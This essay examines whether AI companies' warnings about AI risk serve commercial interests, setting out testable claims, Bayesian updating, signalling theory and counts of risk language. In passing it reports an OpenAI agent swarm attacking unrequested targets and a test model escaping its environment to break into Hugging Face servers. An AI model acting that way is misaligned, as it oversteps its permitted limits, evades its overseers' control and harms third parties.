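# Testing empirically whether AI risk rhetoric serves commercial interests

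## The accusation that AI companies profit from warning about AI

The leaders of the top AI companies have warned for years that their technology could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Few industries talk about their products this way, and many critics have concluded that the warnings are a kind of advertising. They reason that a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and therefore worth buying, funding and perhaps leaving in the hands of the people who built it. Defenders of the companies, and some people who strongly dislike them, reply that the warnings are sincere or correct.

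Risk rhetoric here means public statements by an AI company or its leaders that AI could cause severe harm, from mass job loss to human extinction. The hype hypothesis is that AI companies use risk rhetoric because it brings them money, customers or favourable rules.

### The companies and what they warn of

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes a rival called Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a vice president at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk runs SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

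Training these models is very expensive. Google DeepMind can draw on the profits of Google's search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and access to their models, but they grew on money from outside investors, and by September 2026 both were considering a stock market listing. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position has more reason than usual to care how powerful its products look.

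Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "we face existential risk." In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns of dangers including losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He does not regard disaster as inevitable, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he rejected "doomerism", by which he meant both fatalism and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* also predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Both the warnings and the promises assume that AI will soon be extraordinarily capable, and this shared assumption makes critics suspicious.

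### From criti-hype to the extinction statement

The critics' favourite word for this, "criti-hype", predates ChatGPT and originally described the work of technology critics. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced it in a 2021 essay whose title Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* gives as *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted by Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). These critics repeated companies' inflated claims about their own power, but presented that power as bad instead of good.

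*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, gives the example of US senator Jeff Merkley, who worried in 2021 that governments could use emotion recognition systems to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. He was assuming that the systems work. A rule written to address his worry would do little for a job applicant who got a low score from a faulty emotion detector. Joseph Bernstein similarly argued that alarm over Facebook's power to swing elections supported the company's pitch to advertisers, as Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recounts.

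With generative AI, the charge of criti-hype shifted from critics to the companies, which now seemed to be producing it themselves. Brian Merchant made this accusation early, in the Los Angeles Times. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, he wrote that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Particular products have drawn the same suspicion, including GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI held back for some months in 2019, and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026.

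Two public documents from the spring of 2023 became reference points in this argument. In March an open letter, signed by Musk among others, called for a moratorium on training more powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a nonprofit, wanted to make it easier for people to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, all signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who created modern deep learning, and many professors with no AI company to promote, so each side of the argument has been able to cite signatories who fit its view.

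### September 2026

The dispute moved beyond newspaper columns during one week in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," anticipating that objection. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

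Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks did minimal damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He mentioned in passing that Anthropic's work on risk had already drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests.

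*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by the news site Axios, gives a timeline of the responses to the essay. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the general direction at 7 p.m. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

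The accusations came just as quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), a first-day report, quoted the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Late that night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Essays for and against the companies' sincerity continued to appear through October. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation and the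 steps Anthropic had taken towards them on its own.

### The case against the companies

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson makes the commercial version of the accusation in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026). She writes that since the generative AI boom began, technology leaders have talked up the dangers of the systems they are trying to sell, and that it has "worked brilliantly". By April 2026, she notes, Altman and his peers had moved from warning about threats to civilisation to warning that AI would destroy jobs. The warning about jobs is even closer to a sales claim, because an employer who hears that software will soon do the work of an office full of people might want to buy it.

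Investors are the other audience for these warnings. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), by the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, argues that stories about rogue agents and the end of civilisation win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), by Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, explains why investors might respond. Because the technology is expensive and its business model uncertain, he argues, the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, or it becomes hard to say what all the capital is for. The investments pay off only if people let AI into every part of their working and private lives, and software powerful enough to wipe out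 humanity could presumably handle everyday tasks such as email. He also observes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the alarm of March 2023, so the warnings did not scare investors away.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril adds a political motive. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making in Europe. He recounts how American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. AI executives instead emphasize the dangers of their products, and Kayser-Bril thinks this helped them politically. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes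 and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. He thinks talk of future catastrophe made those present harms look small and presented the companies as the only people able to control their creations. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, on his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He also writes that none of the executives who had called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it.

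*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an academic critique, describes the same diversion. It treats existential risk as a case of "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow current and urgent problems.

Kayser-Bril believes the warnings help companies escape regulation, whereas Sacks suspects the companies of seeking it. The accusation is strongest when it does not assume a plot. Kayser-Bril raises the possibility of a secret meeting in 2023 but thinks it more likely that executives simply noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not". Seymour, in Jacobin, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He thinks sincere fear still helps the companies commercially, because it gives conscientious people a reason to build the dangerous machine: if they do not, worse people will. On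 this view, a lab may owe part of its funding to the fears of honest researchers.

### The reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that stories that AI warnings are a corporate plot are plainly false. He says that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the leaders who now issue warnings were issuing them before they had companies to promote, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" as a corporate scheme.

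The journalist Garrison Lovely has examined the accusation by looking at executives who do not warn, since one would expect everyone in the AI industry to talk of extinction if doing so were good for business. In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train large models, has compared the technology to a microwave oven. Altman sounded more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, he said he did not think we would all go extinct.

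Some of the companies' fiercest critics join neither camp. The digital rights group Fight for the Future has campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare. Two days after Amodei's essay, its director, Evan Greer, said in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody can really trust "anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. She asked Congress for strict regulation that neither undermines open-source models nor entrenches the largest firms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* similarly argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not extinction is one of them, and that this is a reason to ask why private companies have so much power over it.

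### Motive, effect and truth

Greer's position can sound contradictory. It isn't, and seeing why takes most of the confusion out of the dispute.

Suppose a burglar alarm salesman tells a householder that break-ins on her street have doubled. We can ask why he told her (his motive), whether she bought an alarm (the effect), and whether break-ins have in fact doubled. Police records answer the last question, regardless of whether he earns a commission.

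The salesman's commission does matter if the householder has no records to consult. His word is then her only evidence, and she should give it less weight than a neighbour's. But discounting it only returns her to what she believed before he rang the bell, and gives her no reason to think the street is safe. Outsiders are often in her position with the newest AI models, because the companies that train them hold much of the information about them. Those companies' motives are therefore worth investigating, but even proof of the worst motives would not settle whether AI is dangerous.

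Effects are also a poor guide to motives. In *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026), Olson reports that staff at the labs told her OpenAI's leaders had not expected ChatGPT to set off a market boom, and that the impact of Anthropic's latest products shocked the company. People can profit from a reaction they never planned, and a warning written to attract investors would be just as cynical if it put them off. Over time, however, motives may come to match effects, since a company whose warnings are rewarded has a reason to keep issuing them, whatever its motive for the first.

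Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt because people in the industry really believe AI could kill everyone. Serazio answered that a risk can be both real and lucrative. He is right as a matter of logic, so even a true warning may be commercially motivated.

Much of the argument since 2023 uses evidence about one of these questions to answer another. Alexander shows that Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, which is evidence about Amodei's motives. Serazio can accept all of it, because he claims only that the warnings help to sell AI. The critics have a similar problem. If Kayser-Bril is right about the AI Act, the warnings served the companies well, but that isn't evidence about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Jacobin's Seymour sees that this question needs its own argument. He argues that a language model no more has goals than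 a thermostat does, and whether he is right doesn't depend on whether AI companies profit.

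## Turning the accusation into claims that can be tested

A warning about AI helps a company commercially only if it leads customers to buy the product, investors to buy shares, or legislators to write helpful rules. These groups want different things, so a warning that attracts one may frighten off another. The hype hypothesis is therefore several claims, some of which could be true and others false.

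*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives the fullest list of the supposed benefits. The paper is about the dispute between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about extinction. It claims that talk of extinction helps technology companies with publicity, investment, regulation and recruitment, and draws attention away from their existing legal and ethical troubles. It states this as fact, though it earlier lists it among the questions on which people disagree. It also recommends testing contested claims wherever possible.

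### Five ways a warning could pay

The best-known claim is that warnings serve as advertising. On this account, customers who hear that a model is dangerous infer that it is powerful and buy it for that reason. Karl Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* (2026) describes a week of headlines about Anthropic supposedly calling for a pause as "a lot of free marketing". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

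Danger does not usually sell products, but in an AI model it can be a sign of useful abilities. A model that can break into computers unaided can probably also write good software, so customers can infer something about the product from the danger. Cal Newport (2026) argues in *Dear AI Companies* that the AI companies' behaviour is absurd, and asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames. The comparison is not quite fair, because fire is no use to a truck's owner. For the advertising claim to hold, customers must also care more about the model's ability than about the danger.

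Investors need less convincing that the product works today. If they hear that AI could put most people out of work or kill them, investors may conclude that its owners will eventually earn enormous sums, and pay more for shares in the company. *Russell's Teapot*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, accuses chief executives of keeping investors enthralled with "unfalsifiable predictions" of this kind. But investors must also believe that neither a disaster nor a government will stop the company before they earn a return.

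Critics often conflate two versions of the claim about favourable rules, both of which Bristow and colleagues list. In one, frightened legislators impose requirements that a large company can afford and a small rival cannot. In the other, a company looks responsible by calling for rules on some future superhuman system, while the ordinary systems it already sells escape regulation. A company following the first plan should lobby for heavy rules that apply soon, and a company following the second should lobby against them. A critic has to choose a version before looking at the lobbying records, because otherwise either kind of lobbying would seem to support the accusation. The September proposals added a further possibility, that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead in place. Bradley Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that David Sacks and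 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed this out.

One accusation is that warnings about AI risk distract journalists and regulators, who have limited time. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as military AI systems that help to kill people. Atal Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, thinks the warnings also shift blame. In July 2026 an OpenAI test model escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing it and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ahmadzai argues that calling this AI "going rogue" draws attention to the machine and away from the people who designed a faulty test. Both arguments assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to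 another, which experiments can test.

Finally, warnings may help labs recruit staff. Bristow and colleagues suggest that existential risk makes the work sound important and prestigious. An engineer with several offers might choose the lab over a bank, or accept less pay. The same warnings could persuade her to stay away, or to leave as Jacob Coxon did.

| Claim | Audience | Would support it | Would count against it |
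|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Customers | People who read about a model's abilities and dangers will pay more than people who read about its abilities alone | They will pay the same or less |
| Warnings attract investment | Investors | A company's value rises after a warning that contains no news of better technology | Its value stays level or falls, or the company leaves warnings out of its pitches to investors |
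| Warnings win rules that burden rivals | Legislators and officials | The company asks for rules that cost its rivals more than itself, and gets them | It asks for rules that cost it more than its rivals, or the warnings turn officials against it |
| Warnings distract from present harms | Journalists, regulators and the public | Concern about present harms falls after people hear about extinction | Concern stays level or rises |
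| Warnings recruit staff | Researchers and engineers | Applications rise after a warning, and new staff name the danger as a reason for joining | Applicants withdraw, or staff leave sooner |

Most of these observations concern effects, but a test of intention needs something else, such as internal documents or evidence of what executives expected. For the political claim, there is already a little evidence of both effects and expectations. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in late October that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability" in Washington, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their warnings win officials over. Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, retells a story about expectations from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Mark Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to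 make him tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. So at least one executive expected warnings to cause political trouble for his industry, though this was years before the present boom, and Musk may have expected something different.

### Rival explanations

An observation supports the hype hypothesis only if it would be less likely under another explanation of the warnings. The obvious alternative is that the people giving the warnings believe what they say.

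Newport thinks he can rule this out. He argues that if the companies truly believed their products might cause such harm, the only moral response would be to stop at once and try to stop every other lab. If they do not believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few stockholders. Even if he is right about what they ought to do, people often continue work they think is dangerous, particularly when it pays well. One of Newport's readers replied that fossil fuel companies did this in the 1970s, although those companies hid the danger instead of warning the public about it. An executive may also believe that a less careful company would build the same thing if he stopped. Newport dismisses this excuse, but if such reasoning is common, continued building tells us little about whether executives believe their products are dangerous.

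Founders may also have gone into AI because they were already worried about it. In that case, people who run AI companies would tend to warn about AI even if the warnings earned them nothing. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they told Sam Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Alexander cites a New Yorker account that in 2017 Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as policy and ethics adviser, and that Hedley showed executives a plan to avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of labs. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

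A presentation to colleagues is better evidence of belief than a public speech, because no customers or investors are present. But founders' early worries explain why they began warning about AI risk, not why a company of thousands of people still does so in 2026 or why it issues a warning in a particular week.

Companies issue some warnings for legal reasons. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a prospectus that lists risk factors, and investors may sue if it leaves out a serious risk the company knew about. Cynical and sincere companies will therefore both include alarming paragraphs.

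Technical progress creates a more awkward problem because it can prompt warnings and investment at the same time. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company judged a broad release irresponsible. If money arrives soon after such a warning, the model itself may have attracted it, and investors might have paid just as much had Anthropic described the hacking ability without any alarm. The same problem applies to the September proposals, which Bradley Olson notes followed a run of hacking incidents and impressive displays of new abilities.

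A critic can answer that the abilities are exaggerated. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the suspicion that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before its share sale. If outside tests of the model confirm the claimed ability, a technical advance becomes a better explanation of the warning, and if they don't, the critic's suspicion looks stronger.

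### Believing a warning and profiting from it

People can sincerely believe claims that also benefit their business. The technology investor Gavin Baker, whom Bradley Olson quotes, was sure that Amodei meant his September proposals sincerely, and also thought they "would be good for his business over the long-term". In remarks from June 2015 that Lovely quotes, Altman said in a single sentence that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies".

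A test of the hype hypothesis should therefore examine whether a company's warnings depend on their commercial benefit, rather than whether its executives believe them. An executive might believe a warning and still give it only because it helps the company, while keeping quiet about other dangers that would put off customers. If the hypothesis is true, a company would give fewer or milder warnings once they stopped helping it, whereas if it is false, the company would go on much as before. We can't rerun history to compare the two outcomes directly, but we should expect different behaviour under each when warnings start to harm the business.

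### How far a piece of evidence should move us

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. To update a belief, multiply the odds by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start by giving the hype hypothesis a probability of 50 percent. The rival hypothesis is that the company would issue its warnings whether or not they were profitable. The company then issues a grave warning in the same week as it launches a new model. A sincere company also has reasons to speak that week, because it has just finished its safety tests and reporters are calling, so the timing is weaker evidence than critics often think. Say the probability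 of a launch-week warning is 0.7 if the hype hypothesis is true and 0.6 if the rival is. The ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17, so the odds move from 1:1 to 1.17:1. This raises the probability of the hype hypothesis only slightly, from 50 to 54 percent.

Suppose instead that the company publicly supports a rule that would cost it sales. A company that warns for profit would seldom do this, so we might put the probability of its support at 0.1, against 0.4 for a company that warns regardless of profit. The ratio of the two is 0.25, so even odds become 1 to 4, and the probability of the hype hypothesis falls from 50 to 20 percent.

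Someone who disagrees with these figures can say which one is wrong. A critic might reply that supporting a costly rule is an easy bluff when Congress will never pass it, and raise the 0.1 to 0.3. The ratio is then 0.75, and the probability of the hypothesis falls only to 43 percent. The disagreement is now about whether the rule had any chance of passing, which people can investigate.

Weak evidence can add up if each piece is independent. Ten launch-week warnings, each with a ratio of 1.17, would then take us from 50 percent to 82 percent. But such warnings usually aren't independent. If a company publishes its safety tests with every launch, that one habit explains all ten warnings, and the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

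### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have a theory of when to believe people who have something to gain. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term for talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoffs, so sincere and insincere people can both produce it. The paper shows that whether such talk is informative depends on what the speaker wants.

Their example is Sally, who is applying to a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one. She knows her ability, but the company doesn't. Suppose she would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it. She gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 from the undemanding job if it is low, and 0 from the wrong job. She has no reason to lie, so the company can simply ask her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily check her performance, so she gets 2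 from it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing by asking. In a middle case, Sally would like to exaggerate a little but dreads being promoted far beyond her competence. The company can then learn her ability roughly, but not exactly, by asking her.

If warnings attract money whether or not they are true, AI executives are like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless, and their statements should not change our beliefs. But an executive who exaggerates too much may bring on regulation he would hate, so he is closer to the middle case. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei has said there is a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". On this reasoning, an outsider could infer from this figure that he is seriously worried, without putting much trust in the exact number.

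When talk is not enough, people can show what they believe through a costly signal, an act that would be too costly for someone who did not believe what it conveys. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), a study of how governments make threats and promises credible, sorts the costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what happens later. A government that builds a military base to show it will defend an ally sinks the cost of construction and pays for the upkeep in instalments. If it makes a public promise instead, it ties its own hands, because it incurs a cost only if it breaks the promise. In the fourth category, the sender incurs a cost at once but can partly recover it by keeping its word.

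CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). For example, a developer incurs a sunk cost when it builds expensive testing facilities, and ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models.

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. For three of the four, a small cost was no more convincing than none, and only a high cost raised credibility. A recoverable cost raised credibility even when it was small. The experiments measured what audiences believe, which can be wrong, but audiences seem right to be unmoved by small gestures, because a company that believes none of its own warnings could still afford a token safety grant.

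The cost must also be larger for a cynical company than for a sincere one. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to a report carried by ABC News. A pause can be very expensive, but it can also cost little if it is short or if the company needed the time anyway, and good publicity offsets some of the cost. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell how strongly the pause suggests sincerity.

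Individuals sometimes give clearer evidence of what they believe than companies do. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, as Alexander recounts, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he was saying, but much weaker evidence about the executives who stayed and kept their shares.

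### When warnings and silence both count as proof

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed Coxon's warning in September. According to Axios, many people saw his post as either a disastrous public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing in the weeks before the company's share sale. The post alone is not enough to distinguish between the two.

Critics have also given commercial explanations for reassurance about AI risk. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that talk of danger helped the labs when they were selling a vision but puts off the cautious corporate buyers they need now, so they are toning it down before they list their shares. A commenter on Lovely's article wrote that Altman's behaviour was consistent with hyping the risk of extinction to win funding for OpenAI, then playing it down once that paid better. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible.

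It may even be what happened, since incentives do change. But if a critic counts both warnings and reassurance as evidence of a sales pitch, nothing a company could say would count against her view. The possible outcomes cannot all raise the probability of a hypothesis. In the launch-week example, a warning raised the probability of the hype hypothesis from 50 to 54 percent. Silence must lower it to 43 percent, because a company stays silent with probability 0.3 under the hype hypothesis and 0.4 under the rival hypothesis. If silence would also have raised it, the critic should have started above 50 percent, before seeing what the company did.

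Defenders also tend to fit all the evidence to their view. Lovely reads the early warnings of AI founders as sincere, and attributes the more optimistic tone that Altman and Amodei later adopted mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. He allows that their views may really have changed. But anyone who treats warnings as proof of sincerity and reassurance as sincerity under pressure has made the claim that the founders are sincere as untestable as the claim that their warnings are a sales pitch.

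The remedy is to write down the prediction before looking at the evidence, which even a critic who believes that incentives changed can do. She might predict that once a company earns most of its money from large corporate customers, warnings will become rarer in its sales material but remain common in its appeals to legislators. She should say which statements count as warnings, how many days around a launch she will examine, what she would expect if the rival explanation were true, and what result would change her mind. Ideally, she would agree on all this with someone who thinks the companies are sincere. Bristow and colleagues recommend that opponents collaborate in this way to find the assumptions on which they differ.

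Much of the record of company statements already exists, and anyone likely to study it has probably read some of it. A researcher can still set the rules for classifying statements in advance, then give the texts to readers who do not know when the company published them or what it was selling at the time.

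## Counting risk language in company communications

An AI company's website will contain alarming sentences and usually reassuring ones too, so selective quotation can make the company look alarmist or the opposite. Content analysis, the systematic coding or counting of features in a defined body of texts, makes such selection harder because the researcher decides in advance which texts to include and what to look for, then reports all the results. Journalists and academics have now done this for AI companies several times. We can learn a fair amount from their results about which companies talk about risk, but much less about why.

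### How researchers turn texts into numbers

The choice of texts can decide the result, because a company's safety reports will contain far more risk language than its advertisements. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. They searched each company's website, added its latest annual report and used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. An AI model first screened 13,999 search results, then a person made the final decisions, leaving 539 documents. The team excluded product announcements as marketing. That makes sense in a study of what companies officially acknowledge, but someone testing whether warnings are advertising would want those announcements most.

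The researcher then needs a word list, a coding scheme or both. A word list contains terms for a computer to count, such as "risk" or "deepfake". A coding scheme gives human readers written definitions of categories and rules for hard cases. Saeri and colleagues used 165 search terms to find 7,085 passages, then used a coding scheme to decide whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A passage counted only if the company recognised that the risk existed or was relevant. A general mention of "privacy concerns" did not count unless the company linked them to AI.

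Longer documents tend to contain more mentions of any word, so researchers who count words usually report mentions per 1,000 words. To combine several texts, they can either average the texts' rates or divide total mentions by total words, and the results can differ widely. If a 20-word social media post mentions risk once and a 10,000-word essay mentions it ten times, the post has a rate of 50 and the essay a rate of 1, which average to 25.5. Pooling the texts gives 11 mentions in 10,020 words, a rate of about 1.1. Both calculations are correct, but the average gives the post as much weight as the essay.

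Coding schemes have a different weakness, which is that two people applying the same scheme will sometimes disagree. The simplest check is to have both code the same passages and see how often they match. But if warnings are rare, two coders who label nearly everything "not a warning" will match most of the time even if they are barely reading. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

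kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 100 passages. Both call 8 of them warnings, both call 84 something else, and they disagree on the remaining 8, with each coder calling four of those warnings. They agree on 92 percent of the passages. Each coder labels 12 passages as warnings, so by chance alone they would agree about 79 percent of the time (0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.79). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is (0.92 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 0.62, so 92 percent agreement is decent but not outstanding.

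Saeri and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to code thousands of passages, and had people independently code a random sample of 500 as a check. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and each human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of humans. The model therefore generally agreed with people better than they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the model, but a kappa of 0.43 suggests that readers have quite different ideas of what acknowledging a risk means. A model and a person can also agree because they make the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues reduced that danger by having a person review all the evidence before deciding whether a company had acknowledged a given risk.

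### What the largest companies acknowledge

The 200 companies were the 100 largest publicly traded companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Each randomly chosen company counted as nine, so that the sample represented the top 1,000. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the top 1,000 acknowledged no AI risk in their public documents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70 percent. Among the top 100, the figure was 32 percent.

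Most of these companies only use AI or build it into something else, so their silence about AI escaping human control is not evidence for or against the hype hypothesis, which holds that talk of AI danger impresses investors. All of them have investors to impress, but a supermarket would not promote its own products by warning about AI.

The 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, are more relevant. They acknowledged an average of 8.1 of the 24 risks, compared with 2.9 for the top 100 as a whole. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. If frightening risks made a product look powerful, we might expect more companies to acknowledge misalignment than discrimination, because an AI system that seeks power sounds formidable,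 whereas a biased one sounds defective. Among companies in general, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe 272 experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it.

These results are weak evidence against the idea that grand warnings benefit AI companies commercially in general. Annual reports are an unlikely place for a sales pitch, since listed companies set out risks in them partly for legal reasons, and the team had excluded marketing material, where one would expect to find such a pitch. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they had no publicly traded shares.

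### Anthropic and OpenAI in the Financial Times count

The Financial Times compared those two companies by counting terms related to risk, safety and regulation in official statements, social media posts and contributed articles from 2026 by each company and its chief executive. It published the count in June that year, the month of the American export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) described the controls as a threat to the whole industry's finances. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the results as reported by Digital Today, a Korean technology news site.

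| What the newspaper counted | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risk, safety and regulation terms, per 1,000 words | 5 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Mentions of "risk" | 336 | 30 | 11.2 |
| Mentions of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 | 3.7 |
| Mentions of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 | 12.8 |

Anthropic mentions "risk" eleven times as often as OpenAI, but its rate for the full list of risk terms is about eight times OpenAI's. Someone who wants to make Anthropic look obsessed with danger can cite the larger figure. The two figures differ partly because some of the other terms on the list show a smaller gap between the companies than "risk" does. Rounding also makes the second ratio imprecise. OpenAI's reported rate of 0.6 could be between 0.55 and 0.65, so even if Anthropic's is exactly 5, the true ratio could be between 7.7 and 9.1.

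Raw counts also depend on how much a company publishes. If, to use invented totals, Anthropic's 336 mentions of "risk" came from 200,000 words and OpenAI's 30 from 50,000, Anthropic would have used the word 1.7 times per 1,000 words and OpenAI 0.6 times. The ratio between the companies would be 11 by raw count but less than 3 by rate. The reported rates rule out a distortion this large for the word list as a whole, but not for any single word on it.

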